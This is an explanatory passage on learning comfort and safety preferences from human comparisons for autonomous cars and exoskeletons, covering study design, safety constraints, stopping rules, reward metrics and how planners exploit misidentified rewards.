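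Answers given in a moving car are better, but they depend on the road and the car as well as the controls. *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort* (2022) finds that the type of road is the main factor in passengers' discomfort and that the results also depend strongly on the car. A passenger who feels lane change A on fresh asphalt and B on patched concrete is therefore partly comparing the roads.

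The designer may also have chosen the wrong features. In the example, smoothness measures only the peak sideways acceleration. Passengers may also care about jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which is high when a push to the left suddenly becomes a push to the right. They may also mind a lane change less if they saw it coming. Two rides with the same smoothness score can differ in both respects, and the program then treats the passenger's preference between them as a careless answer.

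Some discomfort builds up over a whole ride. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, predict motion sickness on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 10 (vomiting). They base the prediction on the car's past accelerations and turns, and on whether the passenger is looking inside the car, looking outside or keeping their eyes closed. Five-second clips are too short to show this buildup, so they compare rides of up to a minute. So that the passenger doesn't have to remember each ride, the program takes a continuous emotion score, which a camera system might provide, and assumes that the passenger prefers the ride with the higher average.

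Mo and colleagues tested this on three simulated passengers, each at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness. The average emotion score on test rides was higher after learning in seven of the nine cases. Each case took 256 training rides, which would take a real person more than four hours. Hard acceleration also causes motion sickness, so very different weights on acceleration and motion sickness could explain the same answers. A version that ignored motion sickness scored best in four cases, a version that ignored acceleration scored best in four, and the full version scored best in only one. Adding every plausible comfort feature can therefore make the weights harder to learn, even when each feature matters.

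### The driving style people think is theirs

A designer might try to avoid these questions by copying how the passenger drives. *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019) tested whether people want that. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. On another day, they rode as passengers through four of the situations they had driven, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car and turning at a junction. They experienced each one in four styles: their own recorded driving, another participant's, an aggressive style and a defensive one.

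To keep participants from recognising their own driving, Basu used new scenery, put the situations in a different order and filtered out some of the car's wobble within its lane. Nobody mentioned "driving style" to the participants. They rated each ride for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. Basu scored how defensive each ride was by averaging measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed through turns.

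Overall, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, but most of them didn't realise it. In each situation, between 80% and 93% preferred the ride they thought was closest to their own driving, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which ride that was. The defensiveness of the ride they took for their own had a correlation of 0.86 with that of their favourite ride, but only 0.40 with that of their actual driving. One participant, shown their own driving, complained that it left more room than they would have left.

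The evidence that people misjudge their own driving is stronger than the evidence that they want a more cautious car. The difference in defensiveness was significant in only two of the four situations. In the first situation, several participants had driven more defensively than the "defensive" car, so the average favourite was more aggressive than the average participant. Six of the fifteen never preferred a style different from their own. The statistical test also treated about 60 ratings as independent, although they came from only 15 people. The simulator didn't move, which may have changed how fast the rides seemed.

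Even a small difference matters when a program starts from a demonstration. Suppose our passenger changes lanes in 3 seconds when driving but prefers 3.5 seconds when being driven. A program that took the demonstration as their preference would put their weights at 64 degrees instead of 53, and comparisons would have to correct the error. Asking a question like "Which ride is more like your driving?" would not help, because the passenger would answer based on how they think they drive.

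### Preferences that change with the moment

A passenger may want different things during one journey. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) models each person as having several moods, each with its own weights. Suppose our passenger is usually relaxed and picks the gentle lane change A, but picks B after another car has cut in close ahead. A program with one set of weights would treat these answers as contradictory and estimate that the passenger hardly cares.

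Their program instead asks linked questions. The person watches an opening scene, chooses between two ways the drive could continue, and then chooses between two continuations of the one they picked. The program can then connect a change in the answers with what the person has just watched. If φ is the features of the last clip, the probability that the person is now in mood j is

P(mood j) = exp(b_j · φ) / Σ exp(b_m · φ),

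where the sum runs over all moods m, and b_j is a second set of weights that the program learns along with the reward weights. This version assumes that the person can move between any two moods.

With simulated people, the program learned the weights of both moods, though it was slower to learn what made the mood change. With ten real people, each person's two sets of weights gave average rewards that differed by only 6% to 12%, and participants' ratings of the resulting rides did not depend significantly on mood. The researchers suggest that legal driving leaves little room for differences between moods, and that their simulation may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry. The study doesn't settle whether passengers' preferences change with mood in real traffic.

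Preferences seem to shift with physical conditions. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, had six people try 101 settings of a powered ankle exoskeleton at each of three walking speeds. At faster speeds, people preferred a stronger push that peaked earlier in the step. Six people, including three from the ankle study, also tried settings of an elbow exoskeleton while lifting lighter or heavier loads, either fresh or after 15 or 30 unassisted curls. In both studies, a person's preferences were more alike in similar conditions than in very different ones, although this pattern was almost absent for one elbow participant.

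Baek and colleagues used this pattern to reduce the number of trials. They fitted one Gaussian process over settings and conditions together, so that an answer at one walking speed also affects the estimates at nearby speeds. With five settings tried at each speed, the estimated preferences correlated at 0.72 with those from the wearer's full data, compared with 0.64 when the program learned each speed separately. Learning separately would have taken about eight trials per speed to match this. The saving was smaller for the elbow, about one trial in six. In simulations where preferences in different conditions were unrelated, sharing answers made the estimates worse. A designer could treat wet and dry roads the same way after checking that the passenger's answers on the two are related.

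Some apparent preferences come from people getting used to the machine. In *The Impact of Gait Pattern Personalization* (Luciani, Poggensee and colleagues, 2025), ten people walked for two minutes in each of three patterns that a robotic frame imposed on their legs. One pattern was predicted from the person's build, age and walking speed, one was an average, and one was a randomly chosen recording of someone else. Comfort ratings didn't differ significantly between the patterns, but participants rated the third walk 1.4 points more comfortable than the first on a seven-point scale, whichever pattern it was. They were still confident in their rankings (8.3 out of 10 for comfort).

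The patterns did differ physically. Sensors at the knees measured forces 69 newtons higher on the right and 85 newtons higher on the left with the random pattern than with the average one. A program that learned from these rankings without accounting for order would have come to prefer whichever pattern was tested last. The same effect may have influenced Baek and colleagues' elbow study, which always tested the more tiring conditions later. Some of the shift that looks like an effect of exercise may be due to practice with the device.

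### Preferences that differ between people

Differences between passengers can matter much more than the precision of any one passenger's estimated weights. Suppose half of a taxi company's passengers have the 15-degree weights and half have the 75-degree weights. With a compromise ride of 3.8 seconds, the first group loses 0.13 of reward and the second loses 0.15. Asking a single passenger fifteen well-chosen questions reduces their typical loss to about 0.004.

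But learning a separate reward for everyone is expensive, and someone then has to check every resulting controller. In the United States, powered leg exoskeletons for medical use need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, therefore sort people into a few groups with one reward model each:

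1. Train a network on everyone's recorded motions, without any labels, to predict how the state will change at the next moment. This teaches it useful descriptions of motion without exposing it to careless answers.
2. Give each group its own small reward model on top of that network.
3. Assign each person to the group whose model best explains their labels, which mark single clips as good or bad.
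4. Retrain each group's model on its members' labels, and give everyone else's labels a small weight so that a tiny group doesn't end up with a model based on two or three people.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then train one policy for each group.

In simulated walking and running tasks with few, noisy labels, these policies scored higher than one shared policy or one policy per person on all three of the researchers' measures of overall welfare. The people were simulated too, so the results don't show whether real tastes fall into groups. The taxi company could put a passenger in the right group at least 95% of the time by asking a single question comparing lane changes of 6 and 2.5 seconds.

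The choice is less clear for devices that people wear. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) fits a Gaussian process to one wearer's live answers instead of training a model on many people's answers, which are hard to collect. However, the model has to start from scratch with each new wearer.

### Why comparisons reveal little about safety

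If one ride in 10,000 ends in a collision, a session of 100 questions shows 200 rides and has a 2% chance of including a collision. The program can't drive badly on purpose on a real road to raise that chance. The answers therefore depend on how the passenger imagines a danger they haven't seen.

People also tend to overweight a small risk they have read about and underweight one they know only from experience, since they have usually never seen it happen. A passenger who has taken a hundred close lane changes without incident may come to regard a 5-metre gap as safe. Adjusting β may not correct this, since it didn't help with Ghosal and colleagues' over-optimistic simulated people.

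A simulator can show a crash, but a comparison that includes one has an obvious answer. Suppose two rides are equal except that one includes a crash, which reduces its reward by c. With β at 5, the passenger picks the other ride with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−5c)), which is 99.3% when c is 1 and 99.995% when c is 2. They would almost always give the same answers whether c was 2 or 2,000.

The planner needs to know whether a smaller gap is only uncomfortable or also dangerous. Suppose that A's smaller gap raises the chance of a collision by 1 in 10,000. For someone with the 15-degree weights, A scores 0.354 higher than B before collisions are counted, so the weighted sum still favours A unless the collision weight c is above 3,540. If the designer puts a collision weight that large in the same vector as the others and limits the vector's length to 1, the smoothness and clearance weights have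 a combined length of only about 0.0003. With β still at 5, the model would then predict about a 50% chance of choosing either A or B, however the passenger felt about them.

If the weight on collisions is finite, the planner will accept some risk of a collision in return for enough comfort. This can be reasonable, since anyone who gets into a car accepts a small risk. But the passenger's answers don't determine how much risk to accept for a given gain in comfort, so that depends on the designer's starting belief or the limits on the weights. A collision would also harm the truck driver and the people in the next lane, who weren't asked about their preferences.

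### Safety as a constraint

The usual reply is to remove safety from the weighted sum and have the planner maximise the learned reward only over trajectories that meet a fixed safety requirement. In the lane change, a designer can derive the requirement from physics. A car that gains on the truck at 5 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 3.1 metres to match the truck's speed, and a half-second delay adds 2.5 metres. The designer might add some margin and require a gap of at least 8 metres.

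This constraint rules out any lane change longer than 4.4 seconds. Our passenger's 3.5-second ride isn't affected. Someone with the 15-degree weights, who would otherwise finish a third of a metre from the truck, now gets the 4.4-second ride and loses 0.06 of reward. Everyone whose weights lie below 33 degrees now gets the same ride, so the program needs fewer questions because it doesn't have to tell them apart.

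Setting a constraint still involves a trade-off between safety and comfort. Someone has to choose 8 metres instead of 6 or 12, and a car that was allowed no risk could not drive. But an engineer can calculate, publish and test the limit, which is much harder to do with a weight inferred from a passenger's answers.

A limit also protects passengers whose discomfort has a sharp threshold. One of Mo and colleagues' simulated passengers likes speed until motion sickness reaches 1 on the scale, and is miserable above that. When this passenger was highly susceptible to motion sickness, the learned weights made the car slightly faster, and one of four test rides stayed above the threshold for 7.75 seconds. The average score for the four rides fell from 0.75 to −33. The weighted sum allowed the car to cross the threshold, whereas a planner with an explicit limit would have had to keep motion sickness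 below 1 on every predicted ride.

Mo and colleagues fix the weight on collision risk at half of the total objective, so the passenger's answers change only the other weights. A separate supervisor checks the next 1.5 seconds of every plan and replaces the command if the car is about to leave the road or come too close to another vehicle. There were no collisions in almost 3,500 simulated rides, and the supervisor intervened on 1.6% of the control steps during learning.

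The backup systems also had problems. On 49 steps, the supervisor found no safe command and chose the one that delayed the predicted violation longest. On 106 steps, the supervisor or the planner's emergency fallback exceeded the car's motion limits. The highest sideways acceleration was 11.7 metres per second squared, which is above the limit of 2.2 and more than ordinary tyres can grip. To be effective, a constraint has to apply to every program that can steer the car, including the backups.

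### Learning the constraint from labels

Sometimes the designer can't write the constraint down but would recognise a violation. Zhu, Piga and Bemporad (2021), in *C-GLISp*, extended their earlier comparison-based method for tuning controllers to handle this case. After each trial, the calibrator (the person tuning the controller) says whether the trial was feasible, meaning safe and possible to run, whether it was satisfactory, and whether it was better than the best trial so far.

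The program estimates the probability that an untried setting is feasible by averaging the earlier feasibility labels, with much more weight on trials close to the new setting. It does the same for the satisfactory labels. It then picks the next setting by a score to minimise:

score = predicted cost − δ_E × novelty + δ_G × (1 − P(feasible)) + δ_S × (1 − P(satisfactory)).

The predicted cost comes from the comparisons. Novelty is larger for settings far from those already tried. The three δ values weight the terms. The program tests its feasibility estimate by predicting each past label from the others, and lowers δ_G if the predictions are poor. This prevents a few misleading labels from ruling out a good region.

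They reran their earlier overtaking test, with Zhu again as the calibrator. Zhu judged the trials by these criteria:

1. The trial is feasible. The car doesn't hit the other vehicle or swerve from side to side, and the computer finishes each plan in time.
2. The trial is satisfactory. The car moves no more than 5 metres sideways while overtaking, and it drives steadily the rest of the time.
3. Passengers stay comfortable while the car overtakes.
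4. The speed stays close to its target.
5. The steering doesn't change aggressively.

The calibrator always put feasibility first and, when the other criteria conflicted, chose the trial that looked like safer driving. After 50 trials and 49 comparisons, as before, the chosen settings gave a smooth overtaking manoeuvre, again with little computing time to spare.

The benefit of separate labels is clearer in Zhu and colleagues' tests on mathematical functions, each run 100 times. On the function with the most complicated constraint, the newer method ended on a feasible answer in 96 runs. Their earlier method, which used only comparisons and counted infeasible trials as losing, did so in 66 runs, and a standard Bayesian method did so in 33. But when the earlier method found a feasible answer, it was usually closer to the best possible one, because the method hadn't used trials to map the constraint.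 Zhu and colleagues recommend the newer method when a bad trial is expensive or dangerous.

This search still only penalizes infeasible settings, so it can propose an unsafe one, and it needs data from some failures to learn where they occur. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on a real car the designer needs a known limit on the first trials as well.

### Written rules and recorded failures

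Engineers can also write safety requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. The lane-change requirement becomes "at every moment from 0 to 6 seconds, the gap is at least 8 metres", where the gap counts only vehicles in the car's own lane. The usual score for such a rule is the smallest margin at any moment, which here is the smallest gap minus 8 metres. Lane change A ends with a gap of 5 metres and scores −3, so it fails, and B scores 7. A program can check every plan against the rule without asking anyone, and can identify when a violation occurs.

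A rule protects only what the machine can measure. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a program can compute the distance between objects from their positions, but that judging cleanliness takes other evidence. The rule about the truck also doesn't protect the motorcyclist in the next lane.

Researchers train reward models on video for conditions that nobody can write as a formula. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that these models score attempts too highly because they were trained on too few failures. They tested three recent models on recordings of robot arms that people had scored. On simple picking and placing, the models' rankings of two attempts matched people's rankings 72% to 77% of the time. On tool use, the match fell to between 52% and 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. In one recording, a robot was supposed to lift a lid and put it on the table without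 touching a bowl. It knocked the bowl with the lid, and all three models kept giving high rewards because the lid was approaching the table.

Failures are scarce in the data because collecting them takes time on real robots and can damage the robots, and because researchers who train robots to imitate experts delete the bad attempts. One of the three models generates failures by altering recordings of successes, but these don't look like real robot mistakes. Tian and colleagues gave another of the models examples of real failures to use when scoring a new attempt. Written descriptions of the failures hardly helped. Adding video improved accuracy by about 8% on the simple tasks. Adding a moment-by-moment reward for each failed attempt improved it by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain may be smaller on a task with no recorded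 failures.

*Physical AI* reports that RoboReward, a reward model trained on examples that included real failures, invented failures and half-finished attempts, did better on short tasks than larger models. Tian and colleagues want researchers to share the failures that robots already produce and to generate more in simulators. They see simulated failures as a supplement to real ones, not a replacement, because simulators get contact and rare events wrong.

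One objection is that the models need force and touch measurements. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge these recordings from video alone, so the video must contain the information needed. That is true for a lid hitting a bowl, but not for a passenger's comfort, which people can't judge reliably from video. Recorded failures can therefore be used to train a program to recognise a crash, but not to judge how a lane change feels to a passenger.

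### Instructed and felt preferences

Many studies with real people tell participants what to prefer, as Tung, Merker, Knox and their colleagues did. The researchers can then compare the learned reward with a known answer, which is impossible when only the participant knows what they want.

A preference that participants are told to apply is much easier to report than one they have to feel. They know it in words before the first question, and it doesn't change as they get used to the machine. These studies test whether a method can recover a reward from answers, but they leave out most of the difficulties described in this section. A passenger judging their own comfort would therefore probably need to answer more questions than the participants did.

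Baek and colleagues' results show that felt preferences can be hard to predict. Their participants could say that a setting was better than the one before, worse, or about the same, so guessing gives each answer a probability of 33%. After five settings per condition, the model typically gave the wearer's actual answer a probability of 44% for the ankle and 37% for the elbow. More trials improved the predictions. Some of the remaining uncertainty must come from people who couldn't tell two settings apart, a problem an instructed participant would rarely have.

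Both kinds of study are useful if researchers don't confuse them. A designer can test whether the software works by giving people a reward function and asking them to answer according to it. To find out how many questions a passenger will need to answer, the designer has to ask people about their own preferences, in a medium that lets them feel what they are judging.

### Running a session

Several of these findings bear on how to question people about comfort and safety.

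A designer should ask about comfort separately from whether a ride was acceptable. If a passenger finds ride A more comfortable but thinks it came too close to a truck, the single question "Which was better?" hides that conflict. Baek and colleagues had participants label each setting as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable before comparing it with the last one. These labels also show when both options are bad, which a comparison can't. The question should match the purpose. Baek and colleagues asked whether ankle assistance was acceptable for continued walking and whether elbow assistance was helpful. A setting could easily meet one of these standards but not the other.

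Video is good enough for judging distances and failures that anyone can see. To judge sideways force, passengers should ride in a car or a simulator that moves, and compare rides on the same stretch of road. One of Basu's participants, who had earlier said they enjoyed the feeling of motion, complained that the simulator gave none. The other fourteen didn't complain, but people may not notice what a screen leaves out. Rides that could endanger someone on the road should be tested in a simulator, as the 2022 study of car passengers also recommends.

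**Order.** People need time to get used to the machine before their answers are reliable, and the two minutes that Luciani and colleagues allowed weren't enough. The program should also show pairs in both orders. Suppose the later ride always feels better by 0.10, the same amount by which our passenger prefers B to A. They pick B 50% of the time if A comes second and 73% if B comes second. The average is 62%, the same as with no order effect. In the elbow study, Baek and colleagues repeated the first setting at the end, so each setting came second in one pair and first in another.

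Asking some questions again later in the session shows whether the passenger is wavering, adapting or changing their mind. The program should keep the contradictory answers. In Baek and colleagues' study, participants who preferred a setting they had labelled as worse had to answer again until the conflict disappeared, and the researchers kept only the final answers. This corrects accidental answers, but it also discards evidence that a participant was nearly indifferent and can push the estimate of β too high.

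Discomfort from one ride can carry over into the next, so people need breaks between rides. Baek and colleagues gave people at least five minutes between walking speeds, let them rest longer if they wanted to, and let them try each setting for as long as they needed. Luciani and colleagues kept each walk to two minutes to limit fatigue, and suggest a rest between practice and the first test. For motion sickness, it is sensible to wait until the passenger reports no symptoms. Otherwise, nausea caused by one lane change will be counted against the next.

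## Testing the learned reward and deciding when to stop

Each answer usually adds less information than the one before, and *Asking Easy Questions* gives a rule for when to stop asking. The designer assigns every question a penalty in bits, which the program subtracts from the question's information gain. The program stops when the result is negative for every available question.

The researchers prove that stopping there is optimal if the list of further questions must be fixed in advance. Because of diminishing returns, if the best question isn't worth its cost now, no such list will be. The rule can stop too early when the program chooses questions adaptively, because one answer may show which later questions are worth asking.

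### What a question costs

In the lane-change example, the best first question provides 0.51 bits of information. If the program keeps asking the most informative question it can, its uncertainty about the angle after n answers is proportional to 1/√n, so the next answer adds about 0.72/n bits. The cost that the designer chose then determines how long the session lasts.

| Cost of a question | Program stops after | Typical error in the angle | Typical loss of reward |
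|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 7 answers | 7° | 0.008 |
| 0.05 bits | 14 answers | 5° | 0.004 |
| 0.02 bits | 36 answers | 3° | 0.002 |
| 0.01 bits | 72 answers | 2° | 0.001 |

Halving the cost doubles the length of the session, and nobody knows how many bits of information a minute of a passenger's time is worth. The researchers avoided this problem by tuning the cost on 100 simulated people. For each one, they found the cost that would have ended the session once the learned weights stopped getting closer to the true ones. They then used the average cost for 100 other simulated people, and the sessions ended close to the best point. This supports the rule, but tuning the cost required the true weights, which nobody knows for a real passenger.

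After 15 answers, one more reduces the typical loss by about 0.00025 per ride. Over 1,000 rides that adds up to 0.25, about as much as the loss from getting lane change B instead of A two or three times. This total makes it easier for a passenger to decide whether one more answer is worth another 44 seconds.

### Signs that need no price

In *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024), a robot that puts groceries into a refrigerator stops asking about the user's preferences once it has a good enough plan. A language model proposes several descriptions of what the user might want, and the robot makes a plan for each. It stops asking once one of these plans is, on average across the descriptions, within a set amount of the best plan for each.

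Before any answers, the 3.8-second compromise ride falls short by 0.096 on average across our three lane-change candidates. After the ten answers in which our passenger picked B six times, the shortfall is 0.024. A designer who accepts a shortfall of 0.03 would stop there. In Wang and colleagues' tests, where a language model played the user, the robot asked 2.15 questions on average and ended with a preference equivalent to the user's in 58% of cases, both better than the alternatives. But the rule can end the questions even when the right description is missing from the list of candidates.

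A low average loss can still leave a real chance of a large one. After those ten answers, the 75-degree candidate still has a 15% chance of being right, and someone with those weights would lose 0.154 on the 3.8-second ride. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, 2022) has a robot compute an upper bound on its loss that holds with high probability. At 95%, the bound is 0.154 in our example, so the program would keep asking. Trinh's robots learn from demonstrations, but the calculation needs only a belief over rewards, so it works for comparisons too. The robot can also stop when it is confident of beating an existing controller by a set percentage.

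Designers without time for these calculations can watch for simpler signs, such as the belief no longer changing. This can be misleading, because a reward function that can't express the person's preferences also stops improving. In Park and Collins' simulations of exoskeleton wearers, a linear reward levelled off with more than 10% of its predictions wrong, while a Gaussian process continued to improve on the same kind of questions.

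Another sign that the program can stop asking questions is that its planned motion has settled. For example, the timing of a planned lane change may have shifted by less than a tenth of a second over the last five answers. This test checks the motion the passenger will feel, but only in the traffic the program planned for.

Inconsistent answers to a repeated question are normal when the two options are nearly tied, and they show that asking more such questions would waste time. Inconsistent answers to an easy question suggest that the model lacks a feature or that the person's preference shifts. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people whose preferences were unstable or didn't fit the model. In some of these settings, actively chosen questions did no better than random ones or did worse. So when easy questions get contradictory answers,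 the designer should fix the model before asking more.

### What each measure leaves out

With simulated people, researchers often report the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, which makes errors look small. An error of 20 degrees scores 0.94 but lowers our passenger's reward by 0.055, more than half the difference between A and B. Comparing weights can also make harmless errors look serious. Krupa and colleagues' learned cost matrices looked nothing like the hidden ones but controlled the masses well. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues argue for comparing rewards by their effects, such as how they rank trajectories, instead of by their weights.

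Correlating the two rewards over many motions comes closer to this. The best-known version is EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC first removes differences that can't affect the best behaviour, such as a constant added at every step, and then computes the correlation. The result depends heavily on which motions are used. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) found that EPIC failed to predict how well policies trained on learned rewards would perform, because it also evaluated the rewards on transitions unlike their training data. The paper's own measure, DARD, accounts for the machine's dynamics and predicted policy performance better.

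The theory is also unsettled. The EPIC paper proves a bound on the regret of optimal policies, but *STARC* (2023) shows that, under its own definition of worst-case regret, EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. The STARC measures give both, but according to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), they can take about as much computation as learning a policy, which such measures were meant to avoid. All of these measures also need the true reward, so they can't be used to test what a program has learned from a real passenger.

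One way to test the learned reward is to see how well it predicts answers held out from training, which requires only the person's answers. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a similar score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is the share of pairs that the reward orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly, with an adjustment for ties, so 90% accuracy becomes 0.8. Both measures count a mistake about a near-tie as much as one about a crash, and neither tests the reward on motions that nobody compared.

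Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the learned one. It measures the loss that matters, but like EPIC, it can be computed only when the true reward is known. If a policy has to be trained first, high regret can come from either a wrong learned reward or poor training.

People can rate the resulting behavior even when the true reward is unknown, but they can rate only what they see, and a few test rides will probably not include the situations where the reward fails. Asking people to compare the results of two learned rewards, as in *Asking Easy Questions*, shows which result they prefer, but not whether either reward is good.

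The choice of test motions can also hide failures. Merker and colleagues scored each learned reward by the true quality of the 20 motions it ranked highest among about 10,000 ready-made ones. This is a fair way to compare methods, but a planner that builds its own motions can search far beyond that set.

### A reward that predicts well and drives badly

Suppose a program has wrongly learned to give clearance a weight of 1 and smoothness a weight of 0. To test this reward, the designer shows our passenger random pairs of lane changes lasting between 2.8 and 6 seconds and asks which one they prefer. For now, we assume the passenger makes no mistakes. The learned reward always predicts that the passenger will pick the shorter ride. The passenger's favourite lasts 3.5 seconds, so the prediction is wrong only for some pairs that include a ride shorter than that, and it is right for 90% of all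 the pairs.

The planner then searches for the lane change with the highest learned reward and is not restricted to the rides in the test. It chooses a 1.5-second lane change if the tyres allow it.

| Lane change | Learned reward | Passenger's true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 3.5 seconds | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 2.8 seconds | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 seconds | 1.18 | −0.22 |

This ride pushes the passenger sideways four times as hard as B and is far worse for them than anything in the test. The planner found it because it searches for the highest learned reward, and that reward is highest where it leaves out the most of what the passenger dislikes.

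The designer can't rely on a bigger test to find the error. If the passenger answers with the usual mistakes (β = 5), the true weights predict only about 0.4 percentage points more of the answers than the wrong weights do. Detecting that difference would take about 20,000 test answers.

The regret of a planner is at most the error in the reward of the motion it picks plus the error in the reward of the truly best motion. Both errors have to be small, but a test measures the average error over the motions in the data. If the average error is 0.01, a motion that makes up a thousandth of the data can be off by 10, and a motion that isn't in the data can be off by any amount. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves a more general result. A sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret, but for any fixed level of error there are realistic datasets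 on which the planner can still do badly. The problem persists when the policy is penalized for straying from earlier behaviour.

### Reward misidentification in experiments

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of this failure, which they called reward misidentification. They trained neural reward models for three simulated robot arms on 52,326 comparisons each, computing the answers from a hidden true reward. They then trained a policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward.

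| Task | Held-out answers predicted | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Each learned reward scored the bad policy trained on it above the good one, so poor policy training can't explain the gap. The reaching arm folded up and spun. Joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and spinning pushed it far beyond anything in that data. The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. Nearly all the recorded motions approached from the front, so the network had learned to reward moving the spoon further back rather than closer to the mouth.

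Mistaken answers made the policies much worse, even though the learned rewards still predicted held-out answers accurately. In one comparison, a reward with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. EPIC was also misleading. On the motions that people would have compared, a reward learned from mistaken answers was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect answers (0.136 against 0.165, where lower is better), but on motions from policy training the order reversed (0.164 against 0.130).

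More recent work has tested for the problem by reversing a coincidence from training. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, taught a simulated arm to handle the larger of two cubes, which was always red during training. The learned reward predicted 98% of held-out answers, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. When the model worked from camera images, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so it usually chose the red cube even though it was now the smaller one.

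Their remedy is to collect a short reason with each answer, such as "the cube is larger", which a language model turns into a direction in the space where the network describes motions. Training makes the preference depend on the part of the description along this direction and keeps the rest equal for both motions. When training included a second task in which the larger cube was blue, accuracy on the swapped colours was 82% with reasons and 60% without them. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. But a program generated all the answers and reasons, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real people's reasons may be noisy or costly to collect.

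*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets a person correct the scene as well as the robot's motion. Editing the scene can separate features that happen to occur together when correcting the robot alone cannot. The researchers have not yet tested how people choose between the two kinds of correction.

### Asking about the planner's own choice

The most direct remedy is to show the person the motion the planner would choose. Suppose the program asks our passenger to choose between the 1.5-second lane change and B. The passenger picks B 99.6% of the time, but the wrong weights give that answer a probability of only 13%. Each such answer therefore multiplies the odds of the true weights over the wrong ones by about 7.5, and two multiply them by about 56. This works far better than the 20,000 test answers because the question is about the motion on which the two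 rewards disagree most.

It is less effective for a neural reward model. Tien and colleagues repeated the process 50 times, each time comparing ten motions from the newest policy with each other and with the older motions, then training the reward and the policy further. The policies remained poor. A network with many inputs can be wrong in many directions, whereas two weights can be wrong in only one, so correcting one error may just lead the policy to exploit another.

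The motion the planner chooses may also be dangerous to show. Merker and colleagues point out that a robot is unsafe if it carries out any motion chosen for a query, but if a safety filter limits it to acceptable behaviour, the learned reward can't capture what people reject. They showed their queries in simulation, but people watching a screen can't feel a hard sideways push as a passenger would.

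### Testing in new scenes

Hwang and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task. Unless the learner used the reasons well, accuracy on the swapped colours barely improved, because every extra pair contained the same coincidence. Changing the scene helps more than adding comparisons from the same one. For the lane change, the designer could test the reward with the car gaining on the truck at 2 and at 10 metres per second, on a wet road, and with a motorcyclist in the next lane.

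Ellis and colleagues' program favours questions whose answers would make the remaining candidate rewards agree about the new scenes in which the machine will work. In their experiments, this improved results by up to 85% over ordinary information gain when the reward had to carry over to a new setting. Somebody still has to specify those scenes, and if nobody thinks to include one that breaks a coincidental correlation, that correlation stays in the learned reward.

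### Planning with the uncertainty left in

Many programs plan with a single best estimate of the weights and discard the rest of the belief. Suppose the program gives the true weights and the clearance-only weights a 50% chance each and plans for the average. It chooses a 2.65-second lane change, which gives our passenger a reward of 0.82. That is 0.08 less than their favourite ride gives, while planning with the clearance-only weights alone would give 1.12 less.

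The protection disappears if the belief is too confident. If the belief gives the true weights only a 10% probability, the planner goes back to 1.5 seconds. A β set too high or a missing feature can cause such overconfidence. Averaging can't recover the true reward if it isn't among the candidates.

### Limits on the controller

A hard limit doesn't depend on the belief. If the designer forbids any sideways acceleration above 1.8 metres per second squared, the highest in the test rides, the planner with the wrong weights has to choose 2.8 seconds. Our passenger then gets a ride worth 0.85, losing only 0.05, and isn't thrown against the door.

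Tien and colleagues tried a learned limit instead, training a second network to recognise motions unlike the training data and subtracting a penalty for them from the reward. The policies became even worse because they could also exploit the second network's errors. A limit on acceleration or distance, which the machine measures directly, leaves much less to exploit. However, it protects only against harms the designer thought of, and a limit tight enough to keep every motion close to the test data also rules out good motions that nobody has tried.

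### A final comparison with a hand-tuned controller

Before deployment, people should compare the learned behaviour with that of a hand-tuned controller, without knowing which is which. A learned reward can perform worse than a hand-written one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) learned the eight weights of a simulated lunar lander's reward from 148 human comparisons. Policies trained on the learned rewards landed on the pad 50% of the time with the usual training method and 70% with a new one based on the coefficient. Policies trained on the simulator's standard hand-written reward landed on the pad every time.

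In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the new method's reward led to a lap time of 271 seconds, compared with 276 for the standard reward and 278 for the usual method. A program labelled the pairs by lap time, so these results show that the training worked, but not that it captured anyone's preferences.

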